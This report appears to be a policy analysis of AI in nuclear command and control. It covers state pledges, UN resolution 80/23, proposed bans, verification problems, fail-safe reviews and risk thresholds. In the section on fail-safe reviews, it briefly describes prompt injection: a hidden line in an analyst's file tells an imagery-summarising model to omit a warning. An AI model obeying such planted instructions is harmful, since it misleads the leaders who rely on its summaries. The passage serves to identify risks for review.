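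Across these studies, a recommendation could change with the model, the scenario or the language, or when the same question was asked again. One reassuring test is therefore not enough to establish that a model's advice is reliable, especially if the test had no deadline. A model that is restrained in a crisis may be less restrained on other nuclear questions. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Models may also make no concessions in a competitive game, so officials who use them would be wise to ask for the best case for making them.

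The same tendencies may have a safer use. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI to explore how crises escalate, so that leaders can question their assumptions beforehand. A planner running hundreds of simulated crises would be looking for unexpected paths to escalation, so inconsistent answers might even help, as long as nobody mistook their frequency for the probability of a real war.

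The studies do not show how often a model with launch authority would fire, or that it would fire more readily than a person. Claude's refusal to attack cities in 14 appearances also does not show that giving it that authority would be safe. The models' inconsistent answers are a reason not to trust any of them with a launch, but the case against automated launch was already strong. The results matter more for rules on decision support, which a ban limited to the launch decision would not cover.

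## What nuclear-armed states have promised

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China) have publicly promised that people will stay in control of nuclear use as AI develops. None of the four has promised to keep AI out of early-warning systems or to stop leaders from taking advice from AI. The promises they have made are political commitments rather than treaty obligations, so they restrain a government only while it wants to keep them.

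### The joint pledge of 2022

The United States, Britain and France made the widest pledge, in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. They promised human "control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

The pledge covers both informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Informing the decision means detecting a possible attack, assessing it and advising the leader, while executing it means authenticating the order, sending it and firing the missile. The pledge therefore extends to early warning and decision support, which a ban limited to the launch decision would not cover.

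It does not keep AI out of those stages, however. If a model classified a satellite reading as a missile attack and sent the alert straight to the president before any officer had seen it, that would probably break the pledge, because the alert is plainly critical to the decision and nobody was involved in producing it. But if a duty officer passed the alert on, the government could say that a person was involved, even if the officer simply trusted the model. The three governments also did not define "critical". One of them could decide that using a language model to summarise intelligence reports is only administrative work, although the summary might shape what the president believes.

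In Parliament, British ministers repeat a narrower pledge, of human political control. Unlike the joint pledge, it would let a government automate the whole assessment of a warning as long as the prime minister made the final decision.

The United States put the joint pledge into its own policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review committed it to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This is a little stricter than "involvement", because the system has to wait for a person's approval. Because the commitment also covers decisions to end nuclear use, it seems to rule out software that would keep sending prepared strikes after the president had ordered a halt.

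A posture review states one administration's policy, and the next administration can replace it. Strategic Command was still telling Congress in 2025 that a human would be in the loop, but it is less clear whether the Trump administration stands by all of the 2022 wording. When the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) took note of the pledge on "informing and executing" decisions, it attributed the pledge to France and Britain but not the United States. That is weak evidence that American policy has changed, since diplomats may have had other reasons for leaving the country out.

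### What Congress has done

A law would be harder for a president to drop. In April 2023 members of both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapon system that was not under meaningful human control.

The bill's sponsors defined meaningful human control as control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. This was more demanding than a promise that a human will decide. A government that adopted Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could argue that the president had made the decision by choosing responses in advance. It would be much harder to argue that the president controlled the time of launch, so the bill would probably have outlawed that design.

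The bill would have had little effect on early warning. Software could still have detected an attack, recommended a response and proposed targets for officers to choose from. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress did pass a milder provision in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from those in command and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision is part of a statute but does not withhold any money. It is also narrower than the posture review, because it mainly concerns the steps after a decision, while the review extends to the information a president receives.

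### The American and Chinese statement

China did not join the Western pledge of 2022. According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), all five official nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) were increasingly aware of what AI might mean for NC3. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping took a first joint step by affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

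Scharre and Depp, who had argued for an agreement of this kind, call it "a valuable first step" but describe progress since 2024 as modest. The Western pledge had bound only allies, but this time two rivals used the same words, so each can now quote the other's promise if it learns that the other has an automated launch system.

The two presidents promised much less than the Western powers had in 2022, because they mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could detect an attack, assess it, recommend a strike and transmit the order without either country breaking its promise, as long as a person chose to fire. They also did not say when the person must choose, so a leader who switched on a system like Perimeter during a crisis could claim to have made the decision already.

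It is difficult to tell how either country applies the principle. Official policy was so unclear that SIPRI (2026), surveying China, India and the United States, had to supplement official sources with technical journals and media and industry reports. It found that AI was improving China's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance functions. China's promise does not restrict any of these uses.

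The survey looks for the points at which the three countries may be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control". These phrases are not interchangeable, because an officer can control whether a message goes forward without judging whether it is true. If a government intended the distinction, a promise of human judgement would require more of the people who assess warnings than a promise of human control.

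In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue will cover nuclear weapons.

### The General Assembly's resolution of 2025

Non-nuclear states have tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in NC3, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, which covers the General Assembly's disarmament committee. UN General Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as sponsors alongside Mexico. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution as the assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

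The assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. Until states eliminate nuclear weapons altogether, it demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urged nuclear-weapon states to do three things if they had not done so already:

- publish policies confirming that NC3 systems with AI in them will remain under human control and oversight, and put those policies into practice;
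- confirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons";
- voluntarily report on these measures, as far as national security allows.

The assembly did not call for a full ban on AI in NC3. It referred to systems that integrate AI, and so accepted that some NC3 systems would. But its demand goes further than the American and Chinese statement because it applies to the systems themselves, not only to the decision to use the weapons. It would also cover systems without AI, such as the rule-based Perimeter.

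The request for published policies is narrower. It covers only systems that contain AI, and it is addressed to "nuclear-weapon states", a term diplomats normally use for the five countries with official status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that the assembly was not addressing them.

The assembly's concerns included shorter times for action and response, malfunctions, intrusion by attackers, and false outputs from AI. It also listed "cognitive and automation biases", but described them as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. Automation bias mainly affects the people who use a system, so better training data would not fix it. The assembly also did not specify how much time, training or independent evidence a person needs to exercise control.

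In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani raise similar questions. They want states to work out how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how anyone can be accountable when so much is secret. They still consider the resolution significant, though it is not legally binding, because it creates expectations about responsible conduct and gives states a place to discuss them.

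### How far each text reaches

| Text | Legal force | AI in the launch decision | AI in early warning | AI advice to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US, UK and French pledge, 2022 | Political commitment | No launch without human control | Allowed, but people must control critical steps | Allowed, on the same condition |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | No launch without human approval | Allowed, with a human in the loop for critical steps | Allowed, on the same condition |
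| UK pledge of human political control | Government policy | A machine may not hold political authority | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Never became law | No federal money for it without meaningful human control | Allowed | Allowed, but software could not select targets on its own |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in a statute | Positive human action needed to carry out a decision | Allowed | Allowed |
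| US and Chinese statement, 2024 | Political commitment | A human must control the decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Not binding | AI may not start a decision on its own | Allowed, under human control and oversight | Allowed, on the same condition |

The differences would matter for a system that watched for an attack, assessed it and put a recommended response on a prime minister's screen, with no staff involved before the prime minister pressed a button. That system would satisfy the UK's pledge of political control and the American and Chinese statement, because a person would make the decision. It would break the joint pledge of 2022, at least if governments meant "informing" seriously, and would be hard to reconcile with resolution 80/23.

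Whether the resolution covers early warning depends on the definition of NC3. The assembly referred to "command, control and communications systems" without defining them or mentioning sensors. Mennesson and Harjani count systems for situational awareness as part of NC3, which would include early warning, but a state that wanted to exclude its satellites and radars could define NC3 more narrowly.

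### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution

The assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full assembly passed it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS.

The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. The resolution indeed mentioned only one kind of opportunity, using AI to help verify and carry out nuclear disarmament, and did not mention better detection or defence against cyberattack. But it would not have stopped anyone from pursuing those benefits under human control. The three governments had already promised human control over actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions, so the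 omission seems a weak reason to vote against the resolution.

They may have objected more to the form than to the content. Mennesson and Harjani think the states voting against the resolution wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a resolution without legal force can create. A government that promises human control voluntarily is free to interpret its promise. If it instead accepts other states' demand for human control and their request to publish its policies, it can expect questions about whether it has complied. Coaker's refusal to discuss command and control in the House of Lords suggests that Britain would not welcome such questions.

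The United States differed from Britain and France on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which the assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so their objection was specific to the nuclear text. The American objection may have been broader, since Klare reports that the US delegation feared the general resolution would lead towards "a global governance regime" for AI. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024.

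Russia argued that it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss AI in NC3 before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. This is partly reasonable, because only those states know what their systems do, and they would have to make any changes. But the argument would be more persuasive if Russia had offered the others a pledge of its own. China abstained, though its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS.

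Pakistan objected that resolution 80/23 did not capture dangers outside NC3. It also said that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and how much they disclose. The first objection is a good one, since the resolution would not apply to AI-enabled intelligence from outside the nuclear system. But that would be a reason to extend the resolution rather than to oppose human control within NC3.

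Nuclear-armed states can vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch their weapons. Britain opposed it while keeping its own pledge. But the resolution would have allowed AI in NC3 and asked only for human control and oversight. Britain voted against it two years after the Lords committee had asked Britain to seek a ban on AI throughout NC3.

### The five states without a comparable pledge

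Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have published a promise about AI like those of the United States, China, France and Britain. The General Assembly took note of only those four states' declarations, and urged "other similar explicit declarations". The lack of a declaration is not evidence that a state has automated anything, but it leaves other governments with less information in a crisis.

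Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision on nuclear use to the president. This provision does not specify how much of the work a machine may do, and a president could use that authority to activate Perimeter. India's public doctrine similarly reserves the decision to retaliate for its civilian political leaders, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority. Neither rule addresses a leader who relies on a mistaken machine assessment.

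Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it could hardly publish a policy on how it controls them without giving up that ambiguity. It could endorse human control as a general principle for all nuclear-armed states, but it voted against the resolution that would have let it do so.

North Korea has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", under a plan drawn up in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This is pre-delegation, and "automatically" may mean only that officers would fire without waiting for another order. The law is not evidence that North Korea has a machine able to launch its weapons, but like Perimeter, it is meant to deter a decapitation strike.

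### Talks in 2026

King had suggested to the Lords committee that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might take up AI in nuclear systems. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A final document requires consensus, so the treaty's members made no new joint commitment on AI.

Other forums for arms control had also weakened. Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out in his July speech that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired earlier that year. Its expiry left the two countries with the largest arsenals without a treaty to which they might have added a pledge on AI, though it did not change any existing pledge.

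In 2026, governments held three days of talks on military AI in Geneva under the general resolution that the United States had opposed. Most of the discussion concerned conventional war. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that some participants warned that AI in nuclear command and control could cause escalation, and that many insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The measures they considered ranged from non-binding steps to a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. A targeting ban would address a danger that the nuclear pledges do not, because it would affect the conventional campaigns that could threaten nuclear forces. But militaries would find it much harder to accept, given how heavily the United States used AI for targeting in its war with Iran.

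The strongest supporters of limits are states that have already rejected nuclear weapons. On 4 December, at their first review conference in New York, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that, before the conference, a forum of experts heard that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis.

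The parties' declaration named early warning alongside command, control and communications, so it clearly covers sensors, whereas resolution 80/23 left their coverage unclear. The parties warned that AI in these systems could increase nuclear risks, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) mentions no call to prohibit its use in them. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

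Support for human control extends beyond that treaty's members. The treaty has 75 parties, so at least 43 of the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 in 2025 were outside it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The assembly also put AI in NC3 on its provisional agenda for 2026, so the nuclear-armed states could face the question again that year.

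## What a ban could cover and whether it could be checked

Governments that wanted to go beyond pledges of human control could agree on at least five kinds of rule. An example shows how much these differ. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to turn the day's satellite images and analysts' notes into a one-page summary for the head of government. During a crisis, according to the summary, an enemy has moved its missile launchers. The head of government has no time to look at the images and makes a decision based on the summary.

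### Five possible rules

The narrowest rule would ban AI from launch decisions. Johnson suggested such a ban to the Lords committee, and the sponsors of the lapsed US bill drafted a version. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose a related ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. One such system might be Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is reportedly developing. Su, Wan and colleagues think the ban might have to include conventional systems that can also carry nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling a drone conventional.

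A launch-decision ban would rule out the most direct path to accidental war, in which a machine fires without an order. It would also rule out automatic retaliation, which few governments say they want. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". Pakistan, which has no declaration of its own, that year endorsed a non-binding document on military AI calling for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The ban would not prevent inadvertent escalation, because a leader in full control can still act on a false warning.

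A ban or moratorium on particular techniques would keep deep learning, for example, out of NC3 while allowing rule-based software. This option has no obvious sponsor, but Saltini supplies much of the reasoning. She considers current deep-learning models unfit for high-stakes military use and wants a firm line between them and the rule-based programs of the Cold War, although she recommends risk thresholds instead of a ban. A moratorium would reduce the danger of confident, unexplained errors in warning and advice, but it would also give up better recognition of launches. It would not rule out false alarms like those of November 1979 and June 1980, which had nothing to do with machine learning. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) also object that fixed prescriptions can't always keep up with new kinds of failure.

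The full NC3 ban that the Lords committee wanted would remove every escalation risk that comes from AI inside the system, including automated launch and mistaken machine assessments. It would also mean losing predictive maintenance and AI-assisted cyber defence. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces could still use AI as before.

Other proposals would limit AI wherever it shapes the information that reaches NC3, including in systems outside NC3 itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangerous technologies, published a 2023 brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, that urged the United States to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the riskiest military decisions and to keep meaningful human control at each step. Because failures elsewhere in the military can feed into NC3, it also called for audits, simulated attacks and stress tests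 before the armed forces buy an AI system. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) similarly argues that existing initiatives do too little about decision-support software. Such limits address inadvertent escalation most directly, but they would slow the adoption of AI where militaries use it most. They would not stop an adversary from fabricating evidence or hunting for submarines.

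The last option is a ban on interfering with another state's NC3, which both King and Johnson favoured. It would prohibit hacking warning systems or disabling the satellites that serve them, with or without AI. States would give up a way of crippling an enemy's command system, and they would also have to spare some conventional communications where satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages. The ban would not address a state's own mistakes or bind the non-state groups that worried King. A victim might also struggle to tell an intruder who was only spying from one preparing sabotage.

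The imagery model fares differently under each rule.

| Rule | Could the agency still use the model? |
|---|---|
| Launch-decision ban | Yes, because the head of government makes the decision |
| Technique ban within NC3 | Yes, if the agency counts as outside NC3 |
| Full NC3 ban | Yes, on the same condition |
| Limits on systems that feed nuclear decisions | Only if it met the conditions, such as testing and human checks |
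| Ban on interference | Yes, and if the agency counted as part of NC3, other states could not tamper with the model |

Limits on systems that feed nuclear decisions would have to specify what people may do with their output. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, a technical expert pointed out that an algorithm is safer when people treat its suggestions as ideas to check rather than as confirmed. For the imagery model, the limits could require attaching the original images and having an analyst confirm the claim about the launchers before anyone acts on it.

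### What counts as AI, and what counts as NC3

In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford University, describes AI as "just another way of programming a computer", which states could use wherever nuclear forces use computers. Staff who write reports on nuclear weapons in a nuclear command organisation almost certainly have word processors that use AI to suggest how to finish a word. Nobody objects to this, but a full ban, read literally, would forbid it.

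A definition limited to machine learning would avoid this problem but miss Perimeter, and engineers could disagree about whether it covered software that combines learned and conventionally programmed parts. NC3 is also hard to define. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision making, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The same treaty text might therefore cover American satellites but leave it unclear whether Chinese satellites are covered.

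The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee heard two views on whether a treaty needs precise definitions. Lord Mitchell pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define nuclear weapons. King replied that this had not harmed enforcement and that many people saw it as an advantage. For autonomous weapons, he favoured a description based on what a system does and how far people control it, so that new technology would not make the text obsolete. Johnson thought the missing definition had created loopholes and wanted tighter definitions in any new agreement.

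The treaty is a weak precedent for leaving AI undefined. King said disputes about compliance have mostly concerned the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, which inspectors can measure. But his advice to describe functions works well for a launch-decision ban. A rule requiring an authorised person to order each launch at the time of firing would not need to define AI. It would prohibit both a neural network that launches missiles and a fully automatic Perimeter, but still allow a British submarine commander to carry out a letter of last resort.

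Early warning is a harder case, because computers have long detected launches automatically and nobody proposes to stop them. States could prohibit learned models by name, or they could set a standard for all warning software, such as requiring that engineers be able to trace why it raised an alert. That requirement would exclude most deep learning now but admit it later if researchers learned to explain its outputs.

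### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors normally look for physical differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, but inspectors had a physical difference to check because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. AI has no comparable feature. As Johnson told the Lords committee, an observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not its algorithm, and a change of software can turn a "dumb" weapon into a smart one.

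Software is also easy to change. If inspectors examined every program in a warning centre and found no learned model, engineers could install one the next day without building a factory or test-flying a missile, which satellites might detect. Few states would let inspectors in anyway, because anyone who studied the software closely enough to check it would also learn how to attack it. Lin expects verification to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and therefore thinks international agreements to limit AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely.

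Participants in the project by Wehsener and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge methods, which let a program's owner prove a statement about it without revealing the program. A state might use such a method to show that its warning software had passed an agreed test. Inspectors would still need to know that the warning centre was running that software and nothing else.

Another suggestion was to track computing power, since the largest AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest widely applied verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. But the paper's "qualified optimism" mainly concerns limits on developing AI that needs a great deal of computing power, whereas a ban on AI in NC3 would restrict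 how states use a model. A government could legally train a large model for civilian work and then copy it into a command centre, and a small model for recognising launches might never need enough chips to attract attention.

Other governments would therefore have to rely mainly on indirect evidence, such as budgets, contracts, published doctrine and leaks. Such evidence can take years to emerge. US intelligence tracked Perimeter's test flight in 1984, but Blair did not publish his account of how the system worked until nine years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

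### Whether an unverifiable rule can restrain

Whether King was right that even an unverifiable agreement could build confidence depends partly on what a state could gain by cheating. If a government thinks only about its own advantage, it has reason to break a rule when:

gain from cheating > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a state would lose 20 times as much from being exposed as it would gain from cheating, any chance of exposure above 5 per cent is enough to deter it. A rule can therefore work with poor verification if secret cheating brings little benefit.

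A state would generally gain little by breaking a ban on automated launch. A dead hand would lose most of its deterrent value if it were kept secret, and announcing it would mean admitting a breach. A secret system might still reassure the state's own leaders, but a state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can have that reassurance without breaking the ban.

By contrast, AI in early warning or decision support is useful even in secret, because a faster or more accurate assessment helps a state just as much if nobody else knows about it. A state could also expect its rivals to reason the same way and cheat first. King's argument is therefore much stronger for a ban on AI in launch decisions than for a ban on AI throughout NC3.

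A ban can also restrain a government from within. Engineers and officers who know a project is forbidden may refuse to work on it or may report it, and a legislature may refuse to fund it. These checks are stronger in countries with independent courts and a free press, so an unverifiable ban could constrain some states more than others.

An unverifiable rule could also do harm by making leaders complacent. Saltini and Pan warn that promises to keep a human in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of an inadvertent launch below a set limit. A government that believed a rival had removed AI from its warning system might take less care to avoid confusing that system during an exercise.

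### The objections Johnson reported

Johnson told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about three objections to the US bill: it would weaken deterrence, it would leave the president less time, and American restraint would reduce US bargaining power over Russia and China. The first two apply more strongly to a full NC3 ban than to the bill itself.

Slower data processing might do little harm to deterrence, because an enemy considering a first strike mainly needs to know whether enough weapons would survive to retaliate and whether someone could order their use. Faster analysis matters most for missiles in silos, which a president might want to launch before they are hit. A full ban could also weaken deterrence by leaving command networks open to attackers who use AI while defenders are forbidden to. States could instead adopt a partial ban that exempts cyber defence.

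The objection about time is more serious for the United States. If AI could shorten a president's briefing by several minutes, a full ban would deny the president that extra time to decide. Supporters of a ban can reply that the president would gain far more time by abandoning the option to launch before impact. That would be a better remedy, but until a president adopts it, the minutes AI could save have some value. The objection hardly applies to Britain, which could not launch on warning in peacetime.

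Johnson found the argument about bargaining power persuasive, and thought in June 2023 that the attempt to win similar commitments from Russia and China was failing. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, so it had little left to trade on automated launch. China still joined it in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Russia has made no such promise. The earlier US promise did not prevent an agreement with China, at least on a commitment that required little of China.

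Bargaining power matters more for a full ban, because a state that accepted one would give up useful tools. The state could offer a moratorium that lapsed unless its rivals joined by a certain date, but it would then have to know whether they had removed their own AI. That is hard to verify, which makes the objection about bargaining power harder to answer.

Su and colleagues report that officials from some states without nuclear weapons had the opposite worry, that a promise of human control might seem to legitimise human decisions to use those weapons. The United States dropped the promise from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought their support. The General Assembly avoided this problem in resolution 80/23 by demanding human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

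### Does AI in NC3 drive an arms race?

The Lords committee warned that using AI in NC3 could start arms races. Su and colleagues agree that fear of being left behind may push states to adopt more AI, but their examples mostly involve AI outside NC3. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose US submarines. Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads each, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. In both cases the worry was that an opponent could find or stop a state's weapons, and a ban on AI in NC3 would not remove that worry.

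States are also improving their early-warning systems. China is thought to be building a layered network of satellites and radars, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia for long-range radars. But Su and colleagues say nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. There is therefore little evidence of an arms race in NC3 software, although states might be keeping one secret.

The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows how such a race might begin. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. A ban would not give Pakistan more time, so it would have reason to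 reject the ban, or to replace the software by giving officers authority in advance to launch. An agreement between the two countries not to fire missiles near each other's nuclear command centres would address the cause more directly.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state can reduce some of these risks without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The group argues that, because of AI, reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as earlier reviews did, that systems behave largely as designed, that people's judgement remains central, or that testing can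 establish whether a technology is safe.

A review could include the imagery model even though it sits outside NC3. Reviewers might trace how its summary reaches the head of government and which doubts are omitted along the way. They could also feed it doctored photographs to see whether anyone notices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists other weaknesses to look for, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an attacker could add a line to an analyst's file instructing the model to leave out a warning.

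Lin suggests how states could identify lower-risk uses for themselves. The stakes should be low, people should have time to check the output, and there should be a clear way to judge success. It should also be possible to isolate the system if it fails and limit the damage. It helps if businesses are developing similar tools. Companies do develop summarising software, but in a crisis the stakes would be too high for the imagery model to qualify, and people probably wouldn't have time to check its output.

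Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked in March 2023 whether Britain would follow the United States in commissioning a fail-safe review. According to Parallel Parliament, he wanted France to do the same. Baroness Goldie did not commit to one. She expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent and said that people inside and outside the Ministry of Defence already monitored and regulated it, but she would not describe the arrangements in detail. Lord Coaker, then in opposition, pressed her on what part Britain had played in the American review. When he answered for the government in 2025, he mentioned research into the risks of AI but not a review.

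Existing safety checks may be thorough, as Goldie said, but Parliament cannot judge whether they cover AI. Reviewers would also have to return whenever the software or its use changed significantly. Goldie thought the previous American review had taken place in 1991, more than 30 years earlier, whereas a supplier might update a language model several times a year.

### Risk thresholds

Saltini and Pan want states to agree on how much risk is acceptable and let each decide how to stay below that level. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. The alternative is to require a result and leave the method open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 it set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 1,000,000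 chance of a large radioactive release per year of reactor operation.

Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They include launches that a leader orders based on false data, which this report calls inadvertent. Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and traces each way people or machines might catch it. The figures in this example are invented.

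| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A model reports a threat that does not exist | 1 in 10 a year |
| Back-up software fails to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Officers check the source data and miss the error | 1 in 100 |
| The leader orders a launch on the false report | 1 in 200 |

The yearly risk is the product of the four:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00000005, or 1 in 20 million

This is half the limit, so all other kinds of fault combined could add no more than the same amount. The safeguards must also be independent. If whatever misled the back-up software also misled the officers, and they missed the error half the time, the risk would rise to 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the limit. The state would then have to remove the model or strengthen the checks.

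To build an event tree, a government has to state which safeguards it is relying on, and engineers can test some of them separately. An accident-free record would help little, because it would have to last about 30 million years to show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below the limit. No one can measure how often a leader would launch on a false report, so that figure has to be guessed, and a small change in the guess could decide whether the system passes. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states might find the risk impossible to calculate or find even the lowest achievable risk too high.

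A risk threshold avoids the need to define AI, because it applies to the whole system. It doesn't solve the problem of verification, because rivals would have to trust each other's secret calculations. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states met the limit, their combined risk could be as high as about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's software can still reduce the chance of misunderstanding. Wehsener and colleagues group confidence-building measures into four kinds: promises to limit AI in certain systems, shared safety standards, better crisis communication, and training and knowledge exchanges. Each can start small, as when Shanahan said publicly that the United States would not build an AI dead hand. States could go further by agreeing on standards for testing AI and letting inspectors check that they follow them. The UN General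 Assembly also called for confidence-building measures in resolution 80/23 but did not specify any.

Su and colleagues recommend rules on behaviour, modelled on the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities. These rules might limit provocative uses of AI, such as tracking another state's submarines. Other states can sometimes observe what ships, aircraft and satellites do, even when they can't see the software, so some breaches would be easier to detect than a hidden model in a command centre.

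They also suggest hotlines, particularly between India and Pakistan, for incidents involving AI. If a software fault sent an uncrewed vehicle towards a missile base, its owner could explain the fault before the other side treated it as an attack. The message would have to reach the right people in time, unlike Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch.
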